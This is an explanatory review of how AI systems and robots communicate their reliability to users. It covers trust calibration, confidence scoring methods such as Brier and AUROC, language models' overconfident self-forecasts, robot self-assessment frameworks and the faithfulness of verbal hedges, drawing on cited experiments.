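# How AI systems communicate their reliability and limitations to users

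## Reliability, trust and the signals that connect them

AI systems answer medical questions, write software, carry parts around factories and steer cars, and all of them fail some of the time. Users often can't tell a failure from a success by the output alone. A chatbot's wrong answer can be as fluent as its right ones, and a car that is about to lose track of its lane drives much as usual. A reliability signal is anything a system or its maker shows that lets a user infer how reliable the system is, such as a percentage beside an answer, the words "I'm not certain", a link to a source, or a chime when the driver must take the wheel. A signal's channel is the medium that carries it, such as a phrase, a number, a light, a movement, a notice or even a product's name.

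Before chatbots, engineers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, encountered this problem in cockpits and control rooms. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), the standard review of that work, opens with pilots who left the autopilot on while it flew an Airbus A320 into a crash, and with the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, who did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. The review also describes the opposite case, in which paper mill operators rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the equipment's potential benefit.

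### Reliability, trust and reliance

A system's reliability is how often it succeeds at a given task under given conditions. A success rate of 80% means little without the task, the conditions and the definition of success. *Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) includes all of these in a robot's "proficiency", which covers the chance and extent of success within a time limit, across a set of variations in the environment, and relative to the standard that the setting demands.

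Trust is the user's expectation that the system will do what is needed. Lee and See add that it matters only where the user is uncertain and has something to lose. Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the system's output or leaving a task to it. Users overrely when they rely on a system where it fails, and underrely when they do not rely on it where it would have succeeded. Older literature on automation uses the terms misuse and disuse. More trust is therefore not a goal in itself. Pagliarani, Stölzle and colleagues (2026) make the same distinction for robots in *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction*. They ask designers to work on trustworthiness, which is a property of the machine, because trust belongs to the person.

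Trust and reliance usually go together, but not always. For *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students while the students compared explanations of electrical engineering problems. Some explanations came from people and others from AI, and some contained planted errors. The students thought highly of human teaching assistants but seldom went to them for fear of looking incompetent. They relied heavily on AI, even though they thought poorly of it because it invented facts and was weak at mathematics. One student called it terrible at maths but said it was the only option at two in the morning.

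Eight interviews can show that this combination exists, but not how common it is. Surveys of programmers suggest that it is not rare. In the 2025 edition of the annual survey by Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, the share who used AI tools or planned to use them rose from 76% to 84% in a year, while the share who trusted the accuracy of AI-generated code fell from 43% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever, but trust is slipping* (2025). The next edition, Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), drew 30,903 responses from 169 countries. TechRadar's *New study shows concerning rise in developer burnout* reports that 65.9% of respondents worked with AI assistants or agents. Only 6.6% trusted AI with important decisions, but nearly half trusted it where they could verify its work, according to ITmedia's Japanese coverage,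 *PythonでもSQLでもない、2026年「最も使う言語」* (2026). Figures for use are only a rough measure of reliance, because a programmer who tests every piece of generated code before keeping it can use the tool a great deal while relying very little on any single unchecked output.

Lee and See explain the gap with a chain from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. A reliability signal informs the user's beliefs, at the start of the chain. Workload and the user's confidence in their own skill affect later steps and have little to do with the signal.

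*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of 22 experiments, concludes that trust questionnaires do not show whether people relied on the right answers. Counting how often people accept advice does not show this either. In most of these experiments, a person decides alone, sees the AI's advice and then decides again. The traditional scoring method counts every wrong final answer that agrees with wrong advice as overreliance, even if the person had chosen that answer before seeing the advice. A newer method covers only cases where the person and the AI disagreed at first and one of them was right. It measures how often people switched to correct advice and how often they kept a correct answer despite wrong advice. Ten of the 22 experiments used the traditional method and ten used the newer one, which makes their results hard to compare.

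Records of real conversations show what a user typed next, but *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) notes that they reveal little of the user's private beliefs and later decisions. Users also may not distinguish trust from related concepts as researchers do. In *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026) report an online study in which 418 people in the UK looked at an AI's assessments of skin lesions. Participants could hardly separate their trust in a prediction from its trustworthiness or likely accuracy, so an answer to a question about trust may be a guess about accuracy.

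### How well trust fits the machine

Lee and See judge trust by how well it fits what the automation can do, since a high level of trust that suits one machine can be wrong for another. One of their three measures is calibration, which is how closely trust matches the system's actual capability and reliability. Trust above that level is overtrust, and trust below it is distrust.

Resolution is how closely differences in trust match differences in reliability. Suppose a chatbot gets 98% of a person's spelling questions right and 62% of their tax questions, but the person expects 82% on spelling and 78% on tax. The person's average expectation is correct, and they rightly expect better answers on spelling, but resolution is poor because a 36-point difference in reliability produces only a 4-point difference in trust. The person will trust the tax answers too much, and that will cost them money.

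Specificity is how closely trust is tied to a particular part of a system or moment of its use. Trust has high functional specificity when a person judges each function and mode separately, and low functional specificity when they hold one opinion of "the chatbot" or "the car". Temporal specificity is how closely trust follows changes in the system's reliability from moment to moment. A driver whose trust in automatic steering doesn't change when snow covers the lane markings has trust with low temporal specificity, even if that trust is accurate over a whole year of driving.

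A fixed line under every answer warning that the AI can make mistakes might lower a user's average trust to the correct level. It cannot improve resolution, because it is the same for good and bad answers.

A person's general readiness to trust machines is a poor guide to how well they will notice a machine's failures. Lee and See discuss an experiment in which people who scored high on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation detected 53.4% of the machine's failures when its reliability stayed constant, compared with 18.7% for those who scored low. One possible explanation, which Lee and See think worth testing, is that trusting people adjust their trust more readily when the machine's performance changes.

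### Confidence as a number

Many AI systems can attach to an output a probability that it is correct. There are several ways to compute this probability, each with different weaknesses. Confidence is calibrated when it matches the success rate, so that 70% of the answers given at 70% confidence are right. *Who Should I Trust* (Ma, Lei and colleagues, 2023) uses a well-calibrated score as the system's likelihood of being correct. Even with good calibration, some answers at 95% will be wrong and many at 55% will be right, so it takes a large batch of answers to check whether the scores are calibrated.

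To be useful, confidence scores need discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well confidence separates the cases a system gets right from those it gets wrong. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and get 800 right. System A assigns 80% confidence to every answer. System B assigns 95% to half of its answers, of which 475 are right, and 65% to the other half, of which 325 are right. Both are perfectly calibrated, but only B's scores discriminate. If a user has time to check 500 answers, system A gives them no reason to pick one answer over another, and they will find about 100 of the 200 mistakes. With system B, they can check the 65% group and find 175.

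The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950, takes account of both qualities. Write the outcome as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, take the gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, square it, and average over all answers:

Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (confidence − outcome)²

Lower scores are better, with 0 being perfect, and a system that states 50% confidence in every answer scores 0.25. For system A, each right answer contributes 0.2² = 0.04 and each wrong one 0.8² = 0.64, so the score is 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. For system B, the 95% group averages 0.0475 and the 65% group 0.2275, which gives 0.1375 overall. B's score is lower by 0.0225, or 0.15², because each of its two confidence levels is 15 percentage points from the shared average of 80%. Among calibrated systems with the same accuracy, a wider spread of confidence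 always gives a lower score.

The Brier score can mislead when quoted alone. Suppose system C sorts its answers into the same halves as B but shows 99% and 90% where B shows 95% and 65%. Its Brier score is about 0.17, worse than A's, because its figures are too high. A user who takes those figures at face value will accept far too many answers, but one who ignores their size and checks the lower half will still find 175 mistakes, which is not possible with system A.

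Roboticists can plot discrimination as a curve. The robot refuses the tasks it rates as riskiest, and the curve relates its accuracy on the remaining tasks to the share refused. Norton and colleagues list such curves among the measures of a robot's self-assessment. If system B declined the questions on which it reported 65% confidence, its accuracy would rise from 80% to 95%, whereas system A could decline half of its questions and stay at 80%.

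Whether a user should rely on an answer that is 65% likely to be right also depends on how accurate the user would be alone. The answer would help someone who gets half of such questions right, but not a specialist who gets nine in ten right. Ma and colleagues therefore object to designs that steer people away from the AI whenever its confidence drops below a fixed threshold, since the person may do even worse alone. People also judge their own accuracy badly, so seeing the AI's confidence isn't enough for them to tell which of the two is more likely to be right. In an experiment with 293 participants, who predicted from a person's details whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year, Ma and colleagues tested designs that estimated the accuracy of both the human and the AI on each case. These designs led to more appropriate trust than showing the AI's confidence alone, especially where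 the AI was wrong.

### The loop between robot and user

Norton and colleagues arrange the steps between the system's estimate and the user's decision in a four-stage loop. Their running example is a robot that collects bolts and screws in bins and takes the bins to a person who builds gearboxes.

1. The robot assesses itself. It computes a low chance of lifting a bin full of screws.
2. The robot communicates the assessment, here in a spoken sentence to the effect that it will probably drop the bin.
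3. The human works out what the message means. In the example the person hears it, does not see why the chance is low, and asks.
4. The robot perceives the human's response. It registers the question and goes back to the second stage with a more detailed message.

If the person had changed something about the task instead, the robot would have returned to the first stage and made a new estimate. A robot without the necessary sensors skips the fourth stage. A printed warning has no fourth stage, because it stays the same whether or not anyone has understood it.

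A system can communicate its reliability before, during or after a task. A prediction beforehand lets the person decide whether to hand the task over. A signal during the task allows a change of course, as when a robot requests help after failing to grasp a screw a set number of times. A report afterwards describes what worked, for instance that the robot delivered a bin but took longer than the time allowed, and can guide both inspection and the next assignment. The same division applies to other systems. A car's manual describes the conditions for automatic steering before the trip, a chime sounds during it, and a software agent summarizes its work when it has finished. A correct warning may be worthless if it comes at the wrong moment, for example when a chime sounds after the driver's last chance to brake.

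The framework proposes what to measure and draws largely on neighbouring research. Norton and colleagues acknowledge that experiments have not yet validated some of the measures. The framework also assumes that the person gave the robot its task and has some experience with it, so it does not cover bystanders.

At the second stage, the designer chooses a channel, which limits what the message can contain. Sound suits short messages that need an immediate response, while a screen is better for messages that are complex, spatial or needed again later. Movement can point directly to objects in the room. Channels also differ in the kind of information they supply. Lee and See sort the grounds for trust into performance (what the automation does), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). A percentage describes only performance, while a product's name may suggest a purpose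 without giving any evidence of performance.

| Channel | Example | Usual moment |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "I may have the date wrong" | During or after |
| Number | 65% beside an answer | Any |
| Source | A link to the document behind a claim | After |
| Notice or document | A manual that lists unsuitable road conditions | Before |
| Sound | A chime that calls the driver back to the wheel | During |
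| Light | A lamp that indicates which way a robot will turn | During |
| Movement | An arm that strains at an object it cannot lift | During |
| Report on finished work | A software agent's list of the tests it ran | After |
| Name, advertisement or demonstration | The brand name of a driver-assistance package | Before |

### Where the chain can break

The robot's estimate may be wrong, in which case communicating it clearly only spreads the error. Even when the estimate is right, the robot may be unable to express it. Norton and colleagues describe a robot that cannot specify which object is in its way, so its message leaves out the one fact the person could act on.

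On the human side, they distinguish perception, comprehension and projection, three levels taken from research on situation awareness. Suppose the robot says it will probably fail to fetch the large screw. Perception fails if the listener catches only the first few words. Comprehension fails if the listener knows only of small screws and thinks the robot means those. Projection, the use of the message to plan ahead, can fail even if the listener understands every word. The listener might stand the screw upright to make it easier to grasp, when the problem is that it is too big for the gripper.

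Other breaks are harder to notice. A person may feel sure what the robot will do next because of an incorrect self-assessment, so a user's confidence doesn't prove that the signal was good. The robot and the human may also share a mistaken expectation. Some damage happens before the loop starts. A misleading product name can fix what the buyer expects, and Pagliarani and colleagues point out that a robot's friendly appearance creates expectations before the robot has shown what it can do.

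Even if a signal changes what users believe about a system's reliability, other factors also affect how much they use it. Lee and See mention operators who trust the automation and intend to use it but don't have time to engage it. The students Pal and colleagues interviewed knew that AI makes mistakes, but one admitted to using it far more than was probably wise because it let them check things in private without being judged.

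## How a system estimates its own chance of success

A reliability signal can be no better than the estimate behind it, and language models and robots make that estimate in quite different ways. A developer can read the probabilities a language model computes as it writes, sample several answers and check whether they agree, or ask the model for a numerical estimate of its chance of being right. None of these methods requires retraining, although developers can also train models to state better-calibrated confidence.

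### Reading token probabilities

A language model writes one token, a word or part of a word, at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token it could write next, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

p(token) = exp(score / T) / Σ exp(score / T)

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and T, the temperature, is normally 1. When a multiple-choice question is answered with a single digit, the probability of that digit can serve as a confidence score. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) measured this probability in four models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on 1,000 factual questions with four options each.

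Raw probabilities are often too extreme, and a higher temperature flattens them. Suppose the four options have scores of 10, 6, 4 and 4. The first option gets a probability of 98% at a temperature of 1, but 54% at 4.1. Kumaran and colleagues chose 4.1 for GPT-4o because it minimized the expected calibration error on a separate set of 1,000 questions. This error is the average gap between confidence and success rate across bands of answers with similar confidence, weighted by the number of answers in each band. GPT-4o's error after rescaling was 0.046, or about five percentage points. Rescaling corrects inflated probabilities but does little to separate right answers from wrong ones, because the options keep their order at any temperature.

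This method takes almost no extra computation, since the model computes the probabilities anyway. The developer needs access to those probabilities, which some providers of closed models don't give, and a set of questions with known answers for the rescaling. The method is harder to apply to free text than to multiple choice because the probability is split among different wordings of the same answer. "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The French capital is Paris" can each have a low probability even when the model almost never names another city.

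### Sampling and counting agreement

Sampling avoids the problem of wording because it compares whole answers. A program asks the model the same question several more times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and uses the share of new answers that match the first as the confidence score. More elaborate versions group the answers by meaning before counting. The method works on closed models, but each extra answer takes about as much computation as the first, and a few samples give a coarse score. With three extra answers, the only possible scores are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1.

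A worse problem is that the samples all come from the same model and can share its mistakes. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) put 99 trivia questions to DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5. DeepSeek Flash got nine wrong, and on four of those all three extra answers repeated the error. Sonnet 5 got eight wrong, and all three extra answers repeated the error on two of them. More samples would measure the model's consistency more precisely, but they would not distinguish a falsehood the model has learned thoroughly from something it knows.

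### Asking the model for a number

The model can state its confidence as a number with its answer, or a second request can show it the answer and ask for the probability that it is true. Both methods work through an ordinary chat interface. Meyer and colleagues compared these numbers with agreement between samples using AUROC, which measures discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

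| Method | Extra requests per answer | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number stated with the answer | 0 | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| Number requested afterwards | 1 | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 3 | 0.765 | 0.790 |
| Average of stated number and agreement | 3 | 0.973 | 0.926 |

The method that uses the least computation did very well here. With only eight or nine errors per model, a single question can change these figures noticeably, so the differences among the values above 0.9 mean little. Agreement scored far lower for both models, and averaging it with the stated number did not reliably improve the results.

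Good discrimination did not guarantee good calibration. When Meyer and colleagues asked DeepSeek Flash for its confidence after it had answered, it gave an average of 78%, although 91% of its answers were right. The phrasing of the request also affected the estimates. Keeping each answer fixed, they asked once for the probability that it was right and once for the probability that it was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The two estimates differed by an average of 4 to 8 percentage points, and 4% to 9% of the answers crossed an 80% threshold. If a product flags every answer below 80%, the developer's choice of phrasing could therefore determine whether users see a warning on up to 9% of answers.

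Scoring errors can also make a model look overconfident, because confident right answers get counted as wrong. Automatic scoring at first marked "Hazell" wrong because the answer key had "James Hazell". Meyer and colleagues checked every supposed error by hand, which raised DeepSeek Flash's measured accuracy from 86% to 91%. Studies that skip this check may exaggerate overconfidence.

### Does confidence affect what a model does?

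A model might state a percentage only because its training text is full of people who say they are 90% sure. Kumaran and colleagues tested whether a model's confidence also affects its behaviour. They first made GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. Then they added a fifth option, to abstain, and warned that some questions might have no correct answer, although all of them had one. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right. Its token probabilities from the first round predicted which questions it would abstain on much better than the questions' difficulty or wording did. When its confidence was about 77%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer.

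To test whether confidence affects abstention, researchers used Gemma 3 27B, a Google model whose internal activity they could read and change. They measured the difference between its activity on questions where it strongly favoured an answer over abstaining and its activity on questions where the margin was small. They then added or subtracted scaled versions of this difference while the model answered 500 new questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions when its activity was left unchanged, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% under the low-confidence push and 53.7% under the high-confidence push.

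The experiment shows that an internal state controls abstention, but it is less clear that this state is only confidence. The direction came from the margin between answering and abstaining, so it may partly encode a tendency to abstain. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in confidence and 26% to a change in the decision rule, but their measure of the shift includes the probability of the abstain option, which is very close to the behaviour they want to explain. The first-round result is better evidence for the role of confidence, because the model had no option to abstain when they measured its confidence.

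They also asked all four models to rate their answers in words, on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". These ratings distinguished right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did, but they improved predictions of when a model would abstain. The two measures correlated only weakly, at about 0.3 to 0.4. A product that displays only one of them may therefore give users an incomplete picture of what makes the model answer or abstain.

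### Forecasts before the attempt

A confidence score helps a user judge an answer they already have, but someone deciding whether to give a software agent an hour's work needs a forecast of its chance of success before it starts. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) reports three experiments on such forecasts, with models up to GPT 5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

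In the first experiment, the researchers showed each model 1,140 short Python programming tasks and asked for the probability that it would succeed at each one. They had the model attempt the tasks separately. They switched off hidden reasoning so that a model could not solve a task before estimating its chance of success. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing tasks they could do from tasks they could not. More capable models were not generally better forecasters. Only the Claude family improved at forecasting from one model to the next.

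In the second experiment, a model received nine work contracts in a row and could accept or decline each one. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and the model had a 50% chance of being able to do each task. Accepting everything would earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would average 50 cents per contract. The models saw the results of their earlier contracts, and Barkan and colleagues repeated the sequence 512 times. GPT 4.1 hardly changed its behaviour and made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the time, and its profits rose. It earned more by being more selective, although it had not become any better at telling feasible tasks from infeasible ones. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own forecasts, so their losses came mainly from overestimating their chance of success.

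The third experiment followed ten models through 499 longer tasks from SWE-Bench Verified, a collection of real software repairs. After every action, the model estimated its chance of eventual success. As the models learned more about the tasks, all the Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident on average, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models' confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to complete, which at first made their estimates better at distinguishing successes from failures, but it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. For someone watching an agent work, rising confidence late in a task is therefore weak evidence that the task is going well. Models with extended reasoning did no better than those without it.

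Newer models still overestimate their chance of success. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) asked three models to forecast their success at command-line tasks, such as configuring a server, from the task description alone. The tasks were divided into an easier set of 100 and a harder set of 89. GLM-5.2, one of the strongest models with openly available weights, overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points on the easier set and 15 on the harder one. Tmax-9B, a small model that can run on a consumer device, overestimated its rate by 22 and 24 points, and Qwen3.5-9B, the model Tmax-9B was built from, by 38 and 41. On one task, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B both forecast an 88% chance of success, but GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none.

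GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier set was 0.21, which is better than the small models' 0.30 to 0.40 but still not good. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 72.8% of its attempts, so predicting a 72.8% chance of success for every task would score about 0.20. If a developer measured the success rate of any of these models once and displayed it, users would have a forecast at least as accurate as the model's own, but it would not distinguish easy tasks from hard ones.

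### What a model can predict about itself

A model might predict more about its own behaviour than whether it will succeed. Zeng, Assis and Wang (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling*, built a benchmark from nine types of question, such as how likely the model is to answer an item correctly or whether a change to the prompt would change its answer. They then compared the model's predictions with what it did when run. In one case, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro correctly solved a school maths problem whose answer was 623. Both models predicted that a misleading sentence in the prompt would not change their answer, but it changed the answer to 622 in nine of ten runs for GPT-5.5 and in all ten for Gemini.

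In another case, the researchers showed Claude Opus 4.7 a question with its official answer and asked how likely it was to give that answer. It estimated 60%, but did not give that answer in any of five attempts. The score is 1 minus the squared error, so this estimate still scored 1 − 0.6² = 0.64. Because poor estimates can score this high, Zeng and colleagues subtract the score of a dummy that always predicts the model's average or most common behaviour. The best of 18 models, DeepSeek-V3.1, beat the dummy by only 0.147. The maximum possible margin is below 1 because the dummy already scores well on many questions, but 0.147 still leaves a lot of room for improvement.

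Training on such questions raised the scores of models from three families, but it did not consistently give a model an advantage in predicting itself. A trained Qwen model predicted a Llama model's behaviour better than the trained Llama model did, although in another pairing a model was better at predicting itself. Many self-forecasts may therefore rely on general knowledge of which questions language models get wrong, with little information from inside the model. If so, a developer might get a better forecast for a weak model by asking a stronger one.

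### Robots that check their assumptions

A robot's software works only while certain assumptions about the world and the machine hold, and sensors can check many of them. Designers can base the robot's estimate of its chance of success on these checks. *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (Cao, Gautam and colleagues, 2023) presents a method for doing this. In one test case, a simulated blue robot must find its way through a maze to a red charger before a deadline. Its mapping software assumes that the camera image is clear and that nothing else in the maze is blue or red. The route planner assumes that obstacles stay where they are, and the controller assumes that the wheels turn at the expected speed.

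1. The designers list these assumptions and write a small program, an alignment checker, for as many as they can. They add progress checkers, which measure things like average speed and the share of the distance covered.
2. As the robot moves, the checkers produce a running profile of how well the assumptions hold.
3. The robot searches its records for past moments with the most similar profiles, and looks up how much longer than planned the rest of each run took. This ratio is η in the formula:

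predicted total time = time elapsed + planned time remaining × η

4. It compares the predicted times with the deadline. The share of similar past moments that imply success, with closer matches counting for more, is its estimated chance of success.

Suppose the robot has been moving for 60 seconds, the planner expects another 80, and the deadline is 220. Past moments with 70% of the weight have an η of 1.5, so the predicted total is 60 + 1.5 × 80 = 180 seconds. The others have an η of 2.5, so the predicted total is 60 + 2.5 × 80 = 260 seconds. Only the first total meets the deadline, so the robot's estimated chance of success is 70%.

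Cao and colleagues tested the method on the maze robot, a second simulated robot in a grid of cells, and a real Sawyer robot arm that arranged coloured blocks on a table. In all three, the estimates separated successes from failures well by halfway through the allotted time. The alignment checkers did this much earlier than the progress checkers in the maze and block tasks. When the researchers corrupted the camera image after a minute, the alignment checkers' prediction dropped at once, but the progress checkers' prediction stayed high for a long time because the robot had started so well.

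The method failed when the researchers damaged the robot's wheels so badly that it drove in circles. The checkers detected the violation, but no past run included damage that severe, so the robot kept predicting success. In the block task, a person kept moving each block just as the arm reached for it. The checker for moving objects didn't work properly, and the alignment checkers alone predicted success throughout. The progress checkers detected the problem within 30 to 40 seconds. They are slower, but they can catch problems the designers didn't think to list.

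The maze robot's self-assessment took over 2,700 lines of code, compared with about 1,100 for the software that drove the robot. A designer could instead spend that effort on making the robot fail less often. Cao and colleagues think self-assessment is the better use of the effort where an undetected failure would have serious consequences. They also found that the sensor checkers alone gave most of the benefit in the maze.

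The damaged wheels are a reason to also check whether the robot has any relevant experience. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich (2023), in *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, trained a second model to estimate whether the first prediction is correct. It uses the distance to the most similar past cases, the confidence of the first prediction, the time used so far as a share of the predicted total, and the share of the task completed. On the Sawyer arm, the expected calibration error fell from 24.4% to 2.6%. AUROC rose from 0.774 to 0.948, though the first figure is for separating successful runs from failed ones and the second is for separating correct predictions from incorrect ones. In the maze task, giving the first model more training data raised its AUROC to 0.985, above the second model's 0.939, but left a larger calibration error.

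### Five reasons for doubt

A robot that reports a 40% chance of success gives its user no idea what to change. Factorized machine self-confidence, a framework that *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents* (2018) set out in an early form, splits the estimate by its causes. Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, explain it with a delivery vehicle that must cross a road network in time while a pursuer tries to catch it. The vehicle plans with a model of how the world responds to its actions and a solver, the program that searches for a good plan. The framework has five components:

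- Alignment with user intent is how well the system has translated the user's wishes into its own goal. It falls if the supervisor gives new instructions that the software may have misread.
- Model and data validity is how closely the system's model of the world matches what it observes.
- Solver quality is how good the plan is, given that the solver has to take shortcuts on hard problems.
- Expected outcome assessment is how favourable the likely results are under that plan. Even the best plan may leave the vehicle with poor odds of escape.
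- Historical performance is what past attempts at similar tasks suggest.

Each component has a different remedy. If an extra stop far from the destination has lowered the expected outcome, the supervisor can extend the deadline. If solver quality is low, the vehicle may only need more time to compute. Improving one component can also lower another. A more detailed model of the roads improves model validity, but it gives the solver more to search, so solver quality can fall unless the vehicle gets more computing power.

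The two research groups disagree about where to begin. Israelsen and colleagues object that a complex robot depends on a very large number of assumptions, and that checking them all could take more computing than the robot's decisions. A broken assumption also need not mean failure, since the vehicle may get lucky, for example if the pursuer breaks down. They prefer to compare the likely results with a standard that a person sets. Cao and colleagues had already criticized earlier work on the framework in 2023 because nobody yet had a systematic way to identify all the factors, assess them accurately and combine them. The success of the sensor checkers in the maze suggests that checking a well-chosen subset of assumptions can be enough, at least for a simple robot.

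So far, Israelsen and colleagues have worked out how to compute only two of the five components, expected outcome and solver quality. Both are computed on the assumption that the robot's model of the world is correct. A delivery vehicle with an outdated map could therefore score well on both and still drive towards a bridge that no longer exists.

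## Putting confidence into words

Chatbots rarely show users token probabilities or the agreement between samples. Users instead infer how sure a chatbot is from phrases like "probably" or "I think", or from their absence. Expressing a confidence estimate in words therefore requires a rule for which words stand for which probabilities. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) bases its rule on research into how people interpret such words. "Certain" covers confidence above 90%, "very likely" 80% to 90%, "likely" 55% to 70%, "possible" 40% to 55% and "unlikely" 20% to 30%, with other phrases for the remaining bands. Individual readers may interpret the same word quite differently.

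### Matching the truth or matching the model

Confidence is calibrated when the wording matches how often answers worded that way are correct. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) argue in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that developers should aim for faithful uncertainty, where the wording matches the model's internal confidence, meaning how consistently it would give the same answer if asked again.

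Wording can meet one standard, calibration or faithfulness, and fail the other. Suppose a model that gets 75% of questions right adds "I'm about 75% sure" to every answer. Its stated confidence is perfectly calibrated but unfaithful, because the model would repeat some of those answers every time and change others at each attempt. Now suppose a model has learned a false date for a battle and always repeats it. If it states that date without hedging, the wording is faithful because the answer never varies, even though the date is wrong. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and accept that only improving the model's knowledge will remove them.

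Faithfulness is easier to check because it needs no answer key. A developer can compare the model's response with its responses on further attempts, even for a question that nobody can answer. But a model can be consistently wrong. In the trivia test by Meyer and colleagues, DeepSeek Flash kept repeating some errors, and faithful wording would have presented them as certain.

### Scoring an answer for faithfulness

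The score takes one assertion at a time. Internal confidence is 1 minus the share of fresh samples that contradict the assertion. Decisiveness is the probability that a reader would give the assertion from the wording alone. In practice a second language model estimates it, using examples of how people rate hedges. For an answer with n assertions:

faithfulness = 1 − (1/n) × Σ |decisiveness − internal confidence|

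Suppose a model writes three sentences about a bridge, and a program compares each one with ten further answers.

| Sentence | Decisiveness | Contradicting samples | Internal confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It opened in 1931." | 1.0 | 1 of 10 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| "A local engineer likely designed it." | 0.6 | 2 of 10 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| "It is 412 metres long." | 1.0 | 6 of 10 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

The average gap is 0.3, so the answer scores 0.7. The score does not depend on the bridge's real length. The sentence about the engineer is not decisive enough, and the one about the length is far too decisive. If the model had written "It may be 412 metres long", which has a decisiveness of 0.4, the answer would have scored 0.9.

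A plain average of these scores overstates the faithfulness of a model whose internal confidence is usually high. If that confidence is 1 on 90% of questions and 0.2 on the rest, the model can answer every question without hedging and still average 0.92. Conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG) corrects for this by sorting answers into ten bands by internal confidence, averaging the scores within each band, and giving every band equal weight. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, while a perfectly faithful model scores 1. Yona and colleagues take 0.5 to mean that wording has no relation to internal confidence, and report that the best current models typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

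A model can score above 0.5 even if its hedging is unrelated to its confidence. If it gave every sentence the same middling hedge, with a decisiveness of 0.5, its average gap would be about 0.25 and its score 0.75, but the hedges wouldn't help the reader know which answers to doubt. A rise from 0.5 to 0.7 could therefore come from better-placed hedges or from more of them. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) proposes a revised score, cMFG*, which covers only the range of confidence a model uses. It puts equal numbers of answers in each confidence band to make the estimates more stable, and weights the bands by their width.

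Both scores depend on how people read hedges. But a model might use "perhaps" differently from people and still always use it for the same level of internal confidence, in which case a regular user could learn what it means. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) looked for this consistency in 13 models on 11 datasets. For each hedge, they averaged the model's internal confidence in the sentences that contained it, then checked how well this average predicted the model's confidence in new sentences with the same hedge. For GPT-5, the average error was 0.11 within a dataset and 0.26 across datasets.

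Most models seemed to rank their hedges in much the same order from one dataset to the next, partly because Liu and Cohan counted the absence of a hedge as a hedge of its own. Without that category, the rank correlation for the model Qwen3-32B fell from 0.88 to 0.27. Someone who has learned what "probably" means in a chatbot's history answers can't safely assume it means the same in its medical answers.

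### Why models guess with confidence

When asked what "PGGB" stands for, ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each gave a different wrong answer, and none responded that it didn't know (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026). *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess in a hard exam. The 2026 paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, is a later version of that argument and traces the guessing to two stages of development.

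In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of text. It can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but strangers' birthdays follow no pattern it could learn. Kalai and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, the share of such facts a model gets wrong just after pretraining is at least roughly the share that appears exactly once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear exactly once, the model will invent at least about 20% of all the birthdays, even if the text contains no errors.

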